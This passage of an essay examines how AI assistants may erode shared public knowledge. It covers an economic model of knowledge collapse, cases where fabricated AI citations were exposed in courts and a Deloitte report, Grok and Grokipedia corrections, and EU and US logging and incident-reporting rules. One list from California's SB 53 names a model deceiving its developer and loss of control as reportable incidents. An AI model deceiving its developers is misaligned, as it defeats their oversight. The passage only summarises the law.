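Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, three researchers at MIT, built a mathematical model of how such losses could accumulate. In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how doctors normally prescribe a drug. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's case, such as that patient's other illnesses. When people work on a problem, they learn mostly about their own case but also add a little general knowledge that others can use, as when a programmer posts the fix for a bug. They get no reward for that contribution.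 The AI system gives people good advice about their own cases, which replaces the private benefit of working on the problem, but it does not add to general knowledge.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, so a higher number means a better estimate. Its main quantities are:

- *X*, the precision of the community's general knowledge.
- *e*, a person's effort, which costs e^α/α. The higher α is, the faster the cost rises.
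- *τ*, the precision of the AI system's advice about the person's own case.
- *Y*, the precision of everything the person knows about their own case. It equals s + ae + τ, where s is what they know without effort or AI and a is how much they learn from each unit of effort.
- *b*, the general knowledge that the whole community gains if everyone makes one unit of effort. It grows with the number of people who pool what they learn.
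- *v*, how much the general facts change between one period and the next, as new drugs or software appear.

An estimate with precision z is close enough to the truth with probability G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough, so a person's expected payoff is G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α.

One cycle goes as follows. People inherit the general knowledge X and choose the effort that gives them the best payoff. They learn about their own case, receive the AI system's advice and make their decisions. The community then pools the general knowledge that their effort produced, which raises X to X + be. Finally the world changes and some of that knowledge goes out of date, so the next group of people starts with

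X′ = 1 / (v + 1/(X + be)).

Suppose α = 2, s = 0.5, a = 1, b = 32 and v = 0.25. Without AI, the community settles where people are right about the general facts 92 percent of the time and about their own case 62 percent of the time, so 57 percent of decisions succeed. After an assistant with τ = 4 arrives, people are right about their own case 97 percent of the time, and 89 percent of decisions succeed. But they now have little to gain from working on the problem themselves, so effort falls by 94 percent. The next group is right about the general facts only 83 percent of the time. Effort also helps less when general knowledge is poor, because more decisions fail anyway, so the decline continues for several more periods.

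| Assistant | Decisions that succeed at first | Right about general facts in the long run | Right about own case in the long run | Decisions that succeed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 92% | 62% | 57% |
| Accurate (τ = 4) | 89% | 71% | 97% | 69% |
| Very accurate (τ = 8) | 91% | 42% | over 99% | 42% |

The accurate assistant leaves people better off than they were without AI. The very accurate one helps its first users slightly more, but eventually leaves everyone worse off than they would be without it. These inputs are illustrative, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on s, long-run welfare always falls once accuracy passes some threshold.

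General knowledge can also disappear entirely, depending on the elasticity of effort. This is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 percent, and it equals 1/(α − 1) in the model. If the elasticity is above 4, a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. In that case, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point loses all of it, and a sufficiently accurate assistant causes this loss in every community. The elasticity in the example above is 1, so this collapse does not occur.

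As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues consider suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting its accuracy. Pooling knowledge among more people improves welfare in every version of their basic model. This result favors sharing, but the pooled knowledge in the model comes from people's own effort, so publishing AI answers would add to it only if people then checked and discussed them.

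### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the model identifies a real problem but doubt that it leads to collapse. They object that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the trap depends. They expect it to vary widely, since licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and lawyers learning even when a machine answers well. However, they define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI system's accuracy, not to the reward for effort, so measuring it would not show whether the figure in the original model exceeds 4. Their objection is strong against predictions of total collapse but weaker against the claim that very accurate AI can lower welfare, which holds in the example even with an elasticity of 1.

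Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a large body of results that anyone can use. AI can also make it easier for people to write up and share what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi reply, in effect, that AI's contribution may grow with its accuracy, in which case the stock could rise.

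This objection could change the result completely. If AI supplied a little over a fifth of the general knowledge that human effort used to add each period, 84 percent of decisions in the example with the very accurate assistant would succeed in the long run, instead of 42 percent. Whether AI can do this probably depends on the subject. It can produce reliable new knowledge where a computer can check its output, as in formal proofs and much of programming, but it can't work out a county's new ballot deadline unless someone has published it.

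Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes the model for replacing the whole population each period with an identical one, so generations never overlap. In reality, experienced doctors and Wikipedia editors stay for decades and teach newcomers, which would at least slow the decline.

### Loss or relocation

People may also be having the same discussions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Stack Overflow's decline could reflect a move to private chats and company wikis rather than a loss of knowledge. Where people go matters for error correction because strangers can still object in a Reddit thread, but only colleagues can on a company wiki, and nobody except perhaps the provider can in a chat with an assistant. Cornelißen describes software teams in which five people each ask an AI agent the same question and get five slightly different answers.

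Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, provides some evidence that discussion didn't simply move to another public site. Jiang followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. In quarters when developers produced more code, they also used to review and comment more on other people's work. After mid-2022, that link weakened by about 44 percent. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, the change followed the date each started using AI. It was largest for asking questions and troubleshooting, which an assistant can readily replace, and smaller for first contact with strangers. But a weaker link doesn't prove that public discussion shrank, because AI could have increased the amount of code while the number of comments stayed the same.

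Researchers would need to follow the same people across Stack Overflow, GitHub, Reddit and chat services such as Discord to tell whether discussion has disappeared or moved. If people's posts elsewhere rose by about as much as their Stack Overflow posts fell, the discussion has moved. If the total fell, researchers would need records from companies' internal channels and from AI providers to see whether people still share what they learn with colleagues in writing. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that received AI assistants at different times, and distinguishing people who post less from people who stop altogether. They add that the net effect could be positive if people put the effort they save into harder problems and then discuss those problems in public.

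They would also look for a decline in the quality of AI advice as public knowledge shrinks. Such a decline would be important evidence, but it wouldn't test the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, which keep the accuracy of the advice fixed. In those equations, decisions get worse only because people no longer understand the general facts.

Assistants could also send some questions back to the public. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that AI companies send forums the questions their systems can't resolve, and that the forums choose which ones to publish. The researchers simulated this with Stack Exchange questions and three open models, and compared the results with their estimates for an ideal arrangement in which both sides shared all their information. The forum got 58 to 70 percent of the views estimated for the ideal arrangement, and the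 AI company got 51 to 63 percent of the learning value. They measured learning value by how unpredictable the question's wording was to a model, which is a rough substitute for whether the model would answer wrongly. A system that confidently but wrongly tells patients to take methotrexate daily might never submit the question, because its wording could be predictable.

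## AI answers exposed to public view

Some AI answers become public when a lawyer pastes one into a court filing, a consultant puts one into a government report, or a user posts a screenshot. Strangers can then read, quote and dispute them, much as they could with shared or citable answers. Elon Musk's company xAI publishes AI text from the start, in replies on the social network X and in Grokipedia. How quickly people found the errors in these texts, and what happened next, gives some idea of what wider publication would achieve.

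### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, two lawyers representing a passenger in an injury claim against the airline Avianca cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They filed their brief on March 1, and two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that at least six of the decisions did not exist. The passenger's lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

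This is more notice than AI providers normally give anyone. But the court had power only over the lawyers and could not change ChatGPT, so the next lawyer to ask it for a helpful precedent could get another invented one.

Courts are unusually good at catching cases invented by AI, because the other side's lawyer is paid to look for weaknesses and legal citations are meant to let others look up the case. But the checking is expensive. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling in which New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may harm the reputations of the judges named in them.

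Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases from around the world. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier it had about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly number may now be falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

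The fall is less certain than it looks. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the court's decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. Only about 712 of those were in the database at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 later. The third-quarter figure will probably also rise as he adds more cases.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Professionals still make the mistake, however. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract reprinted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. The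 reply, which only one person had seen, therefore came to light because that person used it in front of an opponent and two judges.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. On July 1, 2025, three days before the final report, department staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were broken links in footnotes, three of which led to "page not found" errors. Staff did not raise the possibility in the list that some of the cited works had never existed.

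According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that the department's report attributed more than a dozen fabricated points to colleagues. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Rudge took the errors to the press, and a journalist's questions reached the department on August 22, less than a month after it published the report. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal judge. The report misspelled the judge's name and attributed the words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

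The department's staff then checked each footnote and marked it as accurate or in need of review. On September 2, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to format citations and summarize a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It had apologized to DEWR for the errors without mentioning AI as the cause. The department asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the A$440,000 contract, and Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte would make a partial refund.

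A corrected version appeared on the department's website on October 3, just before a long weekend and six weeks after the journalist's first questions. The new version left out more than a dozen nonexistent references, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In an apology dated October 14, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that it had not followed its own review and oversight processes.

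Readers learned less from the correction than they would have from a Wikipedia edit history. Deloitte sent the department a copy with every change marked, but under the subject line "Not for distribution". Its letter listed a new passage about the AI tools that the department had approved for analyzing computer code, but no passage about the use of AI on citations, the probable source of the trouble. The public knows about that use partly because the department later released the correspondence under freedom of information law.

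### Screenshots of AI Overviews

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on May 14, 2024, and within about ten days users were sharing screenshots of absurd ones. One suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, recommended eating a small rock every day.

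On May 30, Liz Reid, then the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes. Google would show fewer overviews for nonsensical questions and rely less on satire and forum posts. The changes addressed likely causes of the errors as well as the individual answers, and they applied to every user. A few people with screenshots had brought about these corrections fairly quickly, as a crowd of Wikipedia readers might have.

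But people shared those answers because they were funny. Few people would recognize a wrong dosing interval for methotrexate, let alone share it. A screenshot is also poor evidence, because nobody else can open the original. Reid wrote that some of the most widely shared examples were fakes, including one about smoking during pregnancy.

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests, a less obvious error that took specialists to recognize. Google removed the overviews for the questions the newspaper had quoted, but slightly different wordings still produced them. This was the kind of partial fix Magnus had worried about.

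### Grok's public replies

Anyone on X can ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, a question by tagging it in a post. Its reply is a public post with a permanent address, so it meets most of the definition of a citable answer. Users tagged Grok in more than 7.1 million posts in the last week of August 2025, according to *Grok in the Wild* by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues.

Hardly anyone reads the replies. Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 exchanges between August and November 2025 and checked the replies again after 48 hours. Half had 20 views or fewer, while the original posts had a median of 39,304. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found a median of 44 views per reply across 169,137 exchanges from the previous spring. They suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public one. If one reader in a thousand would notice and report an error, as in the methotrexate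 example, the chance that someone reports it is about 2 percent for a reply with 20 views and 4 percent for one with 44.

Grok's posts also drew 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations, according to *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026). In Mei and colleagues' sample, 56.9 percent of Grok's posts got no reply. About 13.5 percent of the exchanges included a debate with Grok, and 7.9 percent included criticism of it. Some of these users were correcting real mistakes, often about recent events, and Grok sometimes looked up newer information, apologized and changed its answer. Others were objecting to answers they disliked, and the person debating Grok may be the one who asked the question. None of these studies counted how often a second user corrected a wrong reply, so the 13.5 percent is not a correction rate.

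AI answers do contain errors to correct. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. A later version, with 188 posts, found a smaller gap, 57.9 percent against 59.3 percent. People evidently find it hard to judge posts too, and a verdict that differs from one fact-checker's may still be right.

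Grok's replies also give critics little evidence to check. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Volunteers in X's Community Notes program could check Grok's replies. They write short notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. But the volunteers concentrate on posts that start conversations rather than on replies. Users had asked Grok to check 5,384 replies in the data, and only one of those replies had a displayed note. Grok's own answers are also replies, so Community Notes will rarely correct them.

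Grok may even be reducing the amount of checking. Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project how active the notes program would have been without it. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below that projection in the next three months, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*. However, three months is a short baseline for a program that was already declining. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether the post later got a helpful note, but this comparison between posts doesn't rule out a fall across the whole program.

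Exposure can also give an error a larger audience. In October 2025 a draft Community Note wrongly claimed that a news clip of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, and only some users could see it. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of the note spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them.

### Grokipedia's unanswered suggestions

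On average, a Grokipedia article has more readers than a Grok reply, and many readers use the site's suggestion box to report problems. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, examined 34,519 articles that had received at least one suggestion. Together they had received 225,496, an average of about 6.5 each. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* reported in August that Lawfare had found no suggestions accepted or rejected by the system after April 24, 2026.

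The review had therefore stopped for more than three months, and hardly anyone noticed, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026). DiResta, by comparison, waited two weeks for a correction. Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok later began updating articles again, including those on Barack Obama and Musk. Many of the waiting suggestions may have been wrong or malicious, but somebody still had to sort them.

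The main danger described in the theory section was that no reader would notice an error or bother to report it. On Grokipedia, many readers noticed and reported errors, but the process failed at the step after reporting.

Grokipedia can also make private AI answers look like evidence. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an early comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, found Grokipedia articles that cited conversations with Grok as sources. A reader who follows such a citation finds another answer from the same company's AI.

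### Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers

On Stack Overflow, unlike on Grokipedia, experts could vote an answer down, edit it or get it deleted, but they still couldn't keep up with AI text. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and within five days the site had temporarily banned answers written with it. Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022) reports the moderators' explanation that users had posted thousands of these answers, and that someone with at least some expertise in the subject often had to read an answer in detail to check it.

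The problem was that AI answers took less effort to post than to check, as with the AI bug reports sent to curl. If someone needs one minute to paste a question into ChatGPT and post the result, and an expert needs ten minutes to find out whether the code works, each person posting can keep ten experts busy. Before ChatGPT, a wrong answer usually took some time to write too, and experts could often tell at a glance that a beginner had written it.

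ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that the moderators objected to the average accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and threatened sanctions for using it even where the post would normally have been acceptable. They did not claim that every ChatGPT answer was wrong. Under the rule, they did not have to judge each answer on its merits, but they still had to work out which answers came from an AI.

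In May 2023 the company that runs Stack Overflow told moderators to stop removing most suspected AI posts, and many of them went on strike. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) quotes them calling the strike a "last resort". One moderator told DevClass that about 15 of the site's 24 active moderators had joined and that the rest had no chance of keeping up with users' complaints.

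### When exposure leads to correction

Whether public exposure gets an AI error corrected seems to depend on four conditions. Someone must know enough to recognize the error and have a reason to look for it. The wording must stay fixed long enough to check. Critics need a right to reply, meaning that someone who can change the text must consider their objections. Finally, there must be few enough answers for reviewers to keep up.

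| AI text | Someone with a reason to check | Fixed wording | Right to reply | Manageable volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The opposing lawyer | Yes | Yes, the judge has to rule | Yes, at some cost |
| Deloitte report | Scholars whose field it covered | Yes | Informal, through the press and the client | Yes |
| AI Overview | Seldom, unless the error is funny | Only in a screenshot | No | No |
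| Grok reply | Mainly the person who asked | Yes | Only from Grok | No |
| Grokipedia article, mid-2026 | People who know the subject | Yes, while updates had stopped | No | No |
| ChatGPT answer on Stack Overflow, 2022 | Expert volunteers | Yes | Yes | No |

Court filings meet all four conditions and have the best record of correction. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes. But Grok's replies show that a permanent public address achieves little by itself, and Stack Overflow lost control of its AI answers even though the other three conditions held.

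### Errors that nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from errors that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it what share of errors are caught. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court addressed the use of AI, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed suspicions. If neither side has a lawyer and the judge is busy, an invented case may go unnoticed and uncounted. With 2,334 known cases, the total number of bad filings could be 3,000 or 30,000. The known cases also come disproportionately from the United States, where, Charlotin told Robert, court information is easier to get.

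Invented cases are also among the easiest legal errors to catch, since a search for the name finds nothing. Hicks points out that AI makes other mistakes, including arguments that subtly hurt the client. These arguments cite real cases and give the opponent no reason to complain, so the count of invented cases could keep falling while such errors increase.

Some lawyers use research systems that search real cases before answering, but these still gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers must have corrected many such errors before filing, but the database can't show how many they missed.

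A random sample would give a much better estimate. Researchers could draw several thousand filings from court records, check every citation with free tools like those Hicks describes, and count how many of the invented cases opponents or judges had already noticed. If they had noticed 40 of 50, exposure would be working well. Researchers could also check the references in a random sample of consultants' reports that no journalist had asked about. Rudge caught Deloitte partly because the invented works carried the names of people he knew, and most reports will not have such a reader.

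### Standard answers to common questions

If a provider published every private answer, there would be too many for people to check. It could instead publish far fewer and have people check those properly. It would first identify the high-stakes questions that users ask most often, such as how to take a common drug, how long a tenant has to contest an eviction, or when voter registration closes in each state. Experts would write or approve one answer to each question. The assistant would then show that same text to everyone who asked the question, with its date, the reviewer's name and a link. OpenAI partly does this by using voting information from Democracy Works, though ChatGPT can still reword what it retrieves.

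The work would be affordable. If a provider kept 10,000 standard answers and two experts each spent half an hour on every answer twice a year, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time jobs. Even ten times that cost would be small for a company with a billion users. However, an error in a standard answer would reach everyone who asks the question, so the provider would have to respond to objections quickly.

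Each answer would also need a permanent link, and the linked page should record more than the text:

- the question or prompt
- the model version, if a model wrote any part of the answer
- the date
- the sources, with a saved copy of each as it stood that day

The saved copies matter because web pages change. If an answer gives Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, a critic could check the saved copy to see whether the state's page was out of date or the model had misread it. In the first case someone has to tell the state, and in the second the provider has to fix its system.

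Public correction notes would serve the same purpose as Wikipedia's edit history. Each note would show users and other companies the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason for the change. To avoid a backlog like Grokipedia's, the provider could promise a decision with reasons on every objection within a week, and publish the number of objections still waiting. It could also let critics follow changes by topic. A pharmacists' association could follow all changes to the answers on drugs, and political parties would have good reason to follow those on voting.

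Such a system would not cover rare questions. For those, a user could create a permanent link to a single answer and send it to someone who knows the subject. These links would need safeguards, because people have exposed private conversations by sharing chats.

### A shared core with a personal part

A standard answer may suit some people worse than a personalized one. For example, doctors treating certain cancers prescribe methotrexate on several days in a row. A patient with one of those cancers who read the standard answer, "never take this drug daily," might stop a correct treatment, a mistake that a personalized answer can prevent.

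The provider could divide the answer into a shared core and a personal part. The core would state the rule and whom it covers, in this case people taking methotrexate for arthritis. The assistant would write the personal part beneath it, for example about which day to choose or what to do after a missed dose. The screen would label each part, and software could hold back any personal part that contradicted the core. Outsiders could then check the core without learning anything about the patient.

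This protects people only against errors in the core. The antibiotic trimethoprim can be dangerous with methotrexate, and if the personal part told a patient that the combination was safe, nobody else would see that advice. The assistant also has to choose the right core, so before answering it has to ask why the patient takes methotrexate.

How much a core can cover depends on the subject. It can include nearly everything a voter needs to know about a registration deadline. For a disability benefit, it could state the rules, but most people want to know how the rules apply to them, and that part of the answer would stay private.

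### The precedent of advertisement libraries

Targeted political advertising raised a similar problem before chatbots did. A campaign could show an advertisement on Facebook to a few thousand chosen people, and its opponents and the press might never see it. Facebook opened a public archive of political advertisements in the United States in May 2018, and Google followed in August. Anyone can look up an advertisement and see who paid for it, with rough ranges for the amount spent and the number of people who saw it.

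There is little evidence that ordinary voters use these libraries, but journalists and researchers do. During the 2019 British election, First Draft, an organization that studied misinformation, reviewed the advertisements that the main parties ran on Facebook over four days in December. It reported that 88 percent of the Conservative Party's most widely promoted advertisements included claims that the fact-checkers at Full Fact had disputed. Thousands of advertisements repeated a handful of claims, a pattern that no single recipient could have seen. But Facebook did not submit politicians' advertisements to fact-checking, so no one had to correct them after they were exposed.

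The libraries are also incomplete, because they depend heavily on advertisers to declare which ads are political. A 2022 study of Facebook's enforcement by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues found that when an advertiser made no declaration and Facebook had to decide for itself, it was wrong 83 percent of the time. A library of AI answers would have the same weakness if providers alone decided which questions were high-stakes.

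A few regular users may be enough to correct the library of standard answers, since a small group does most of the correcting on Wikipedia too. They would need to search the library by claim as well as by question. A pharmacist could then find every answer that mentions methotrexate and check whether any wrongly say to take it daily instead of weekly.

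## Rules that require records, and the cost to privacy

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have always answered questions in private, but other people can still check their advice, largely because these professionals have to keep records. Hardly anyone wants strangers to read and correct what a rheumatologist tells a patient about how often to take methotrexate, so arguably a chatbot's answers don't need an audience either. However, this comparison understates how often other people check professional advice.

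### Who checks a professional's advice

The rheumatologist writes the dose in the patient's record, where the next doctor will see it. The prescription goes to a pharmacist, who should question a daily dose. A licensing board can investigate complaints and stop a doctor from practicing, and an injured patient can sue. Lawyers keep files that a new lawyer can take over, and an opponent or a judge sees much of their work. In the United States, investment advisers must keep their written recommendations for five years, and regulators can inspect them.

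Someone who asks a chatbot at home how often to take the tablets has few of these protections. The pharmacist who checked the prescription never sees the reply, and no board licenses the chatbot.

A patient can also take the record to a second doctor. Van Such, Lohr and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of Diagnostic Agreement Among Medical Referrals*, followed 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis matched the original for 12 percent and was clearly different for 21 percent. For the rest, the specialists made the original diagnosis more precise. These were puzzling cases, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary visits. Still, a second doctor examines the patient afresh and is therefore a better check than a second chatbot, which often repeats the first one's mistakes.

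### Records reveal more errors than they prevent

Reviewing records finds far more harm than waiting for reports does. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) studied a method called the Global Trigger Tool, using 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Reviewers looked for warning signs, such as an order for an antidote, and doctors then judged whether treatment had harmed the patient. This method found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found 4. Some of the harm was unavoidable, so not all 354 events were errors. Still, an AI provider that waits for users to press the thumbs-down button is using the weaker method.

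Finding harm did not reliably reduce it. Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010) reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007, when much effort was going into patient safety there. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant decline over the six years. Results are somewhat better when reviewers report back to the clinicians. Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012), in *Audit and Feedback*, reviewed 140 randomized trials of such reports and found a median gain of 4.3 percentage points in compliance with recommended practice. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points.

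The gains from logging AI answers may be larger than these modest ones. A hospital has to persuade hundreds of clinicians to change their habits, and some won't, whereas a provider that finds "daily" in its logs can change one system for everybody.

Lawsuits seem to improve medical care less than people expect. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched New York hospital records with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

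Patients can catch some errors if they have the record. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 US patients who had read their doctors' notes online. About 21 percent reported a mistake in the notes, and 42 percent of those patients considered it serious. Nobody checked these reports, but patients know which operations they have had and which drugs they take. They are much less able to catch a wrong dosing interval, because that requires general medical knowledge.

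Regulators can use financial records to find patterns that no single client could see. In 2018 the Australian regulator ASIC published a review of 200 client files from the advice businesses of the country's largest financial institutions. In 75 percent of the files, the adviser had not shown that the advice was in the client's best interests, and 10 percent of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off. Each client had seen only their own advice, which probably looked reasonable.

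### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they do not apply yet. The law requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system once it is in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the law lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. For other systems, the contents depend on the system's purpose, and the law never mentions prompts or answers. A provider might therefore argue that it can log the time and length of a chat without the words.

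Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* singles out data protection law as a possible reason for an exception. Hospitals and other organizations that use a high-risk system have a similar duty.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Parliament and the Council gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

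Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Chatbot providers replace their models often, so they may soon lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

Whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The annex lists uses such as scoring people's creditworthiness, sorting emergency calls and helping judges apply the law, but not telling a patient how to take a drug or a tenant how to contest an eviction. It also lists systems intended to influence how people vote, though a chatbot that gives a polling date would not normally count as one.

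A general chatbot might still be high-risk because of how it is marketed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted those uses. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed AI systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise such systems for recruitment and legal research. On that reading, ChatGPT could need logs because an employer might use it to rank job applicants, and those logs might also cover a question about methotrexate.

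The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples that bear more directly on health and legal advice:

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is | Yes |
| System that suggests to a judge how precedents apply to a case | Yes |
| Tool that helps a party's lawyer prepare court documents | No |
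| Chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and remedies | No |
| Chatbot that answers visa applicants' common questions | No |

The draft separates systems that help officials reach decisions from those that only inform the public. It would not require a court's chatbot to keep a log, even though someone who gets the wrong appeal deadline from it could lose the case without a judge considering it.

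A health chatbot could also be high-risk as a medical device if device law requires an outside body to assess it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* calls this question "highly fact-specific" for therapy chatbots. In the United States, Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, similarly argues that the Food and Drug Administration should act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, whatever the company calls it.

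So a general chatbot probably does not become high-risk just because it gives ordinary health or legal advice. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Incident reports

Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell the authorities about certain harms. In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems begins on the same 2027 and 2028 dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health, so a death might qualify today if a chatbot gave the wrong dose. But someone would first have to connect the death to the chat, and the patient's doctor may not know that the patient had asked a chatbot.

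US state laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's internal parameters that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk
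- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized

A catastrophic risk means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If 60 people died at home because a chatbot gave them the wrong methotrexate dose, the developer would not have to report it, because the deaths would be separate incidents and a wrong dose is not a listed cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but is aimed at similar dangers.

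California also exempts these reports from its public-records law and publishes only anonymized summaries. The pharmacists or rival companies that could look for an error elsewhere might therefore never learn of it, even if it is serious enough to report.

### Officials' chats and companies' chatbots

When officials consult a chatbot for work, the public can sometimes read the answers. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations it had obtained from Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State.

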